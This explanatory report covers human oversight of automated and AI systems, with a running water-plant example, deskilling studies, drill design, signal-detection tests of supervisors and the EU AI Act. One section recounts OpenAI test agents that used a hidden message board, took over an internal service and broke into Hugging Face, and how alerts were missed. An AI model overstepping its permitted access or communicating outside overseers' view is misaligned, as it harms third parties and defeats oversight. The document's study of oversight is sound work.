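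Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with others who expect better explanations and records to solve the problem, but point out that an explanation is useful only to someone with the attention and skill to question it. Better displays also don't fix shifts that are too long or targets that reward quick approval.

The most ambitious objection to human oversight is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will make it unnecessary. Supporters of oversight answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that regulations require oversight now. Users also want conflicting things from flexible systems, so some failures would remain. And if training relies on approvals from inattentive people, it cannot make up for their inattention.

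A short-term decline in performance is well enough supported to design for, while a lasting loss of skill is a plausible risk. Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session, but rest might have restored their performance. Showing a lasting loss would require studies that follow the same people for months. In Dissanayake's experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did. This is slight evidence against a large effect, but 36 people are too few to rule one out.

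### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

Organisations that run many agents cannot have a person approve every action, so they rely on alerts and on staff to interpret them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report that sets out what its staff knew and when.

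| Date in 2026 | What people knew and did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down the same day |
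| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affects its data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads to an investigation, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Responders find evidence of the link, tell Hugging Face, stop the tests and begin containment |
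| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The response was late, although the first alert about the tests came two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June the responders correctly identified the activity and the test it came from, but apparently did not foresee where it might lead. On 5 July others acted within the day, but the service had already been compromised. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

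Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the June alert as a warning sign, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds the observation from May. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But on 27 June the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face, and a test of hacking ability is expected to produce suspicious activity. If staff had stopped every such test at the first alert, they would have stopped many unnecessarily.

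They could have paused the test while they found out more. OpenAI doesn't say how much a pause would have cost, but if the cost were a hundredth of the harm from a break-in, a 1% chance of preventing one would have justified pausing. Someone also needed to connect the observation in May with the alerts in June and July. Each looked like a local problem, and different people seem to have known about each.

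According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's changes since the incident include alerting staff to problems within 30 minutes. Faster alerts help when detection is slow, as it was between the break-in and 19 July, but they would have made little difference on 27 June, when staff received an alert, investigated it and let the test continue.

Outsiders have not checked the earlier alerts or the staff's reasoning in the way they checked the agents' behaviour, and the main evidence for both is OpenAI's own account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

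### Which decisions to send to a person

Suppose the water plant's agent runs 100,000 commands a year, 10 of them dangerous. If supervisors approve every command and catch the dangerous ones as often as Anthropic's testers did, more than eight of the 10 get through. At 5 seconds each, the approvals take about 140 hours a year. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous commands lets fewer than two through. On these figures, automatic review is the better choice for routine commands.

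A person's time is better spent reviewing steps that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the plant's supervisor would see about 800 commands a year, or two a day. If these included all the dangerous commands, one in 80 would be dangerous instead of one in 10,000. The supervisor would also have minutes for each decision, and the queue would stay short when several agents request approval at once.

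A short list does not guarantee careful review. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in each session, and most approved it even though that is not especially rare. If the classifier screens the commands first, the supervisor will see fewer dangerous ones, about one in 470, and may become complacent. No experiment described here has tested whether people do well with two important decisions a day.

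A person should also make some reversible decisions, because they depend on what the user wants. The agent might make the alarm go off less often by raising its threshold or by adding a second sensor. Neither command is dangerous, but raising the threshold would cause the alarm to miss more faults. A supervisor can choose between these options at the planning stage, when changes are easy to make, and should then check the finished work against the plan instead of assuming that the agent followed it.

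### What evidence the person needs

If a prompt shows only a command, the supervisor has to work out its effects. A better prompt states them, for example that the command will delete 4,000 log files and that no backup exists. This information should come from the file system, not from the agent's description, which may be wrong. A valve needs a position switch for the same reason, since it may not have moved as commanded.

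When reviewing finished work, the supervisor needs to know what the tests leave out. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems could highlight untested requirements and help people build tests for them, but they did not try this. The water plant could list each thing the alarm must do beside the test that covers it. If there were no test beside "sounds when the reading falls slowly", the supervisor would know to try that. The supervisor should also decide on the expected result before testing, since in five cases participants had revealing evidence in front of them and did not recognise it.

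### What automatic review can replace

Automatic review can take over the repetitive search for recognisable dangers. Anthropic's classifier blocked as many planted commands late in a session as early on, and a human supervisor is unlikely to be as consistent. The classifier is less reliable at judging whether the user has agreed to a step, and checking individual commands does not show that the finished program does what the plant needs. Such a check also would not have settled whether to let a whole test continue, which OpenAI's staff had to decide on 27 June.

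Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, and says its classifier is not a "drop-in replacement" for careful human review. The plant's alarm is one such system. The agent could edit and test the software freely on a separate copy, with the classifier checking its commands. A supervisor who did not request the change would then simulate a slow dosing fault, check whether the new alarm sounds in time, and decide whether to install it.

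## Training supervisors and testing whether their oversight works

A supervisor who simulates a dosing fault to check a new alarm has to know what a real fault looks like. People learn this through practice, and automation removes most of that practice. Managers therefore need to know which skills their supervisors are losing and whether training has restored them.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

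In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI programs that mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors who get used to this help find fewer adenomas without it. Four Polish clinics introduced one of these programs at the end of 2021, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the program arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

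Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Nobody assigned doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which tends to happen when a high figure is partly luck. Even when using AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients,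 a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. That gap could be chance, but a change in patients or working conditions would explain it at least as well as a loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since tested for a lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

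| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. A modest loss of skill is still possible, because some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and two years of ordinary learning could have hidden a decline. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

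The two studies are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone, which would mean the doctors had changed how they searched but had not forgotten how to do it. This is only partly reassuring for a plant that uses automation every day, because its supervisors would be in the position of the Polish doctors. If the loss was real, those doctors' regular days without AI did not prevent it.

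### What airline pilots forget

Bainbridge expected automation to erode both manual skill and knowledge. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested the two separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

The pilots could still fly by hand. On the way to the airport, with the autopilot and its guidance off, they strayed from the planned course in 1 of 48 cases, although only two of the 16 practised flying this way even occasionally. They controlled their speed less reliably in the hectic minutes after an abandoned landing.

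The pilots had much more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Most could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

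The experimenters also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, as on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four or more times. These pilots noticed the fault but did not work out what it meant in time.

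Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors and struggled longer with the false airspeed. Following along mentally while the automation works may preserve skill, but the correlation comes from 16 people, and weaker pilots may be more easily distracted. The experiment also did not test the same pilots earlier, so it shows which tasks they did poorly but not how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that did measure forgetting. After four months without flying, pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

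### Drills that hold no surprise

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they still had difficulty with the failed instruments in the 2014 experiment. Those who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner, Geven and Williams had suggested a reason in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from the standard training programme: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced these emergencies both in the familiar form used in training and unexpectedly.

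The pilots responded correctly and in similar ways when the events came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure practises the response, but not recognising the failure or choosing what to do. Passing such a drill is therefore weak evidence that someone can handle the same fault when they aren't expecting it.

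Varied practice seems to help. In a later simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar light aircraft for about half an hour. Half knew which failure was coming and repeated each kind several times in a row. The others knew only that something would go wrong, and the kind of failure, its timing and the wind varied. All 20 then faced a new combination, a weakening engine followed by a weakening rudder. Nine of the 10 pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the 10 with predictable practice.

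The pilots in the varied group took longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the training by how smoothly it went would have chosen the worse method. Varied practice taught the pilots how the aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, but it did not make them better at handling surprises in general. When the airspeed indicator failed, a fault neither group had practised, the groups did equally well. The pilots were tested on the same day they trained, so the test does not show how long the benefit lasts.

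### A training plan for the water plant

The pilots' results suggest that the plant should spend most of its training time on diagnosis, because a supervisor who has learned to close a valve will probably remember how. A session every few months is a reasonable start, given how quickly the pilots in 1971 forgot procedures. The plant can adjust the interval when it has test results. Supervisors should know that drills take place, but not when they will happen or which fault to expect. During a drill, they work at a copy of the panel while a colleague looks after the real plant.

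| Simulated case | What the supervisor sees | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The pump and the alarm both fail | Both chlorine readings sink slowly, with no alarm | Close the valve |
| One sensor is dirty | One low reading, one normal | Test a sample, then leave the valve open |
| A sampling pipe is blocked | One low reading, confirmed by a sample from the same pipe | Take another sample elsewhere before deciding |
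| Demand jumps for a few minutes | A shallow dip above the alarm level | Keep watching |
| The power fails while the pump is failing | A dozen alarms in two minutes | Pick out the chlorine alarm and close the valve |
| The valve sticks | The meter still shows flow after the command | Close the second valve by hand |

The dirty sensor and the blocked pipe are ambiguous at first, so the supervisor has to look for evidence that distinguishes the possible causes. The jump in demand requires the supervisor to wait. If every drill ended with a closed valve, supervisors would learn to close it whenever a reading moved. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, report that skilled operators are better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several alarms. This finding comes from research on people who monitor ships remotely,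 and skilled operators differ from novices in more than their training, so it does not prove that drills can teach restraint.

### Testing the supervisors

Training does not show whether the oversight works, so the plant also needs to test it. The tester introduces faults and mixes them with normal cases that look alarming, such as a dirty sensor or a jump in demand. Without the normal cases, a supervisor could get a perfect score by closing the valve at every dip.

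Before the test, the tester writes down the correct response to each case and its deadline. If a valve must be closed within 16 minutes of the alarm, closing it at 17 minutes counts as a miss. The log should record the time of every action and which readings the supervisor opened before acting, so that the tester can identify hasty responses even when they were correct and on time. The tester should keep all the response times, not only the average.

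Half of the cases in such a test may be faults, so supervisors will probably miss fewer of them than on an ordinary night, as the radiologists did with the mammograms. The plant should therefore treat the test results as an upper limit on the share of faults supervisors catch in ordinary work, and add a few seeded faults to ordinary shifts to check how many they catch there.

The plant should also repeat the test after supervisors have worked with the automation for some months, because a test on the first day of use would miss any later decline in their ability to notice errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece on AI in government, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research, without giving figures, that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

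### Telling sensitivity from readiness to act

Suppose 10 supervisors at the water plant and neighbouring plants each handle 20 seeded faults and 20 normal cases that look alarming. Management then runs a campaign for faster reactions and repeats the test with new cases.

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Faults stopped in time | 150 of 200 (75%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Needless interventions | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

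Management might report only the first row and call the campaign a success. To find out whether the supervisors became better at telling faults from normal operation, the tester calculates their sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(rate of needless interventions)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones.

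d′ before = 0.674 − (−1.282) = 1.96

d′ after = 1.036 − (−0.842) = 1.88

Sensitivity hardly changed, but the response threshold, c, fell from 0.30 to −0.10. This measure is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed, so a higher value means that the supervisor needs more evidence before acting. The supervisors had become more willing to act without getting better at recognising faults.

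With 200 cases of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from a fall of about 0.5 to a rise of about 0.3, so a small improvement is still possible. A single supervisor's d′, estimated from only 20 cases of each kind, could be wrong by about 1 in either direction, so managers should not use it to rank their staff. The formula also assumes that the evidence in normal and faulty cases follows two bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, a change in the threshold alone can shift d′ a little.

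### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a supervisor catches all 40 faults in a longer test. If something never happens in n attempts, a common statistical rule says its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. The supervisor could therefore be missing up to about 7.5% of faults (3 ÷ 40). A supervisor with that miss rate would still catch all 40 in about one test in 23.

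If the plant has nine faults a year, missing 7.5% of them would let unsafe water reach the taps about twice in three years. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the plant would need 300 test faults without a miss, which is more than most plants could arrange for each person. It can pool the results of several supervisors, but the pooled rate may look good even if one of them does badly. The faults also have to differ, because repeating the same pump failure 40 times would test only one kind of diagnosis.

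### The machine alone, the person alone, and both together

A supervisor may do well in such a test and still add nothing. To measure the supervisor's contribution, the designer has to run the same cases with the machine alone, the person alone and the two together. The next table compares these three arrangements for the water plant, using the costs of missed faults and needless stops. We assume that supervisors treat real alarms as they treated the cases in the test, and that nobody notices faults the alarm misses. The person alone has no alarm, and we suppose they catch half of the faults in time and stop the supply needlessly 10 times a year.

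| Arrangement | Cost a year, in units |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 4,900 |
| Alarm set to catch 95% of faults closes the valve by itself | 4,800 |
| The same alarm, and the supervisor decides (before the campaign) | 3,000 |
| The same, after the campaign | 2,600 |
| Alarm set to catch 81% of faults closes the valve by itself | 2,100 |
| Alarm set to catch 95%; the supervisor switches to the reserve tank and tests the water | 1,600 |

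The campaign was worthwhile because missed faults are so much worse than needless stops. The supervised system also did better than either the person alone or the machine alone at its present setting. But the machine did better still with a higher threshold and no supervisor. A designer who compares the supervised system only with a badly adjusted machine will overestimate the supervisor's value. In the last row, the supervisor is well worth having because the water test provides evidence that the alarm lacks.

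Gaube and colleagues call a combination of person and AI synergy when it outperforms both of them alone, and regard this as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Synergy was uncommon in the 106 experiments that Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but somewhat worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while tasks such as writing tended to show gains. Adding a person to an AI system that already outperformed them usually made the results worse, probably because someone who knows less than the system cannot tell when to overrule it.

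Those experiments used AI systems that are now old. Newer systems are better at many tasks, so by Vaccaro's pattern losses should be more common. In October 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. Written cases suit a language model because someone has already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, human testers added less than one percentage point to what the classifier caught alone.

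Better results have come from dividing the work differently between people and AI. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 105,000 women, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest while one read the rest. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram. It also required 44% fewer readings and produced hardly any more false alarms. The trial had no group that relied on AI alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists contributed.

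### What Article 14 requires

European law does not ask for any of these comparisons. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The supervisor must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
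- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act also requires that, for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

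These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force a few days earlier. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, so the water plant has until December 2027 if the doser's software counts as AI and as a safety component.

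The Act sets no minimum hit rate and prescribes no test of the supervisors, so a plant could install a stop button, write a manual and hold a training day, and still have supervisors who miss a quarter of the faults. Technical standards could fill that gap, and in 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. The EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight are not a standard, but they also help designers interpret the duty. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but barely cover whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

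### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argued that the evidence shows people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making faulty or controversial systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and nobody asks whether it should use the algorithm at all.

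Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works before the public or its representatives approve the system. Spatola makes a similar point about recent American rules that require human review, which he fears may become "procedural theater".

Supporters of oversight can reply that people do catch some errors, and that removing those people would not improve the algorithm. A caseworker can also hear a claimant's explanation and depart from a rule that plainly does not fit. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they do not address Green's point about legitimacy. If an agency defends a dangerous system by saying that a person checks it, it matters how many errors that person catches. Demanding experimental proof can also do harm, because an agency may keep using an older procedure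 that makes more mistakes while it waits.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, people tend to blame whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human supervisor takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

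The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits Elish's description. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber's decisions had made the crash more likely, but the driver could have looked at the road. Elish warns against ending the inquiry at the supervisor's fault, though her argument does not excuse it. Her argument is strongest where the supervisor had responsibility but no realistic chance to act.

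Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism, acknowledging that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and that in some settings people may be unable to oversee a system at all. They propose assigning oversight deliberately and dividing it into several layers. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, developers watch for trends across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce the rules. They judge the arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, rather than by whether a person was present.

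In Tempe, a second layer would have been someone at Uber who regularly watched the videos of its drivers and saw how often they looked away. Layers also make it harder to blame only the person at the wheel, since other people have duties that an investigator can check. Layers can fail if the people in each one assume that another will catch the error. The framework is a proposal, so an organisation that adopts it still has to test whether the layers work by planting faults and counting how many are missed.

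Under either argument, if supervisors do badly on a test, the operator should try changing the system before changing the supervisors. If trained supervisors at the water plant still miss a quarter of the faults, the plant can give them better evidence, give them more time to act, or have the valve close automatically. If none of these is enough, the plant should not run the doser and describe it as supervised.
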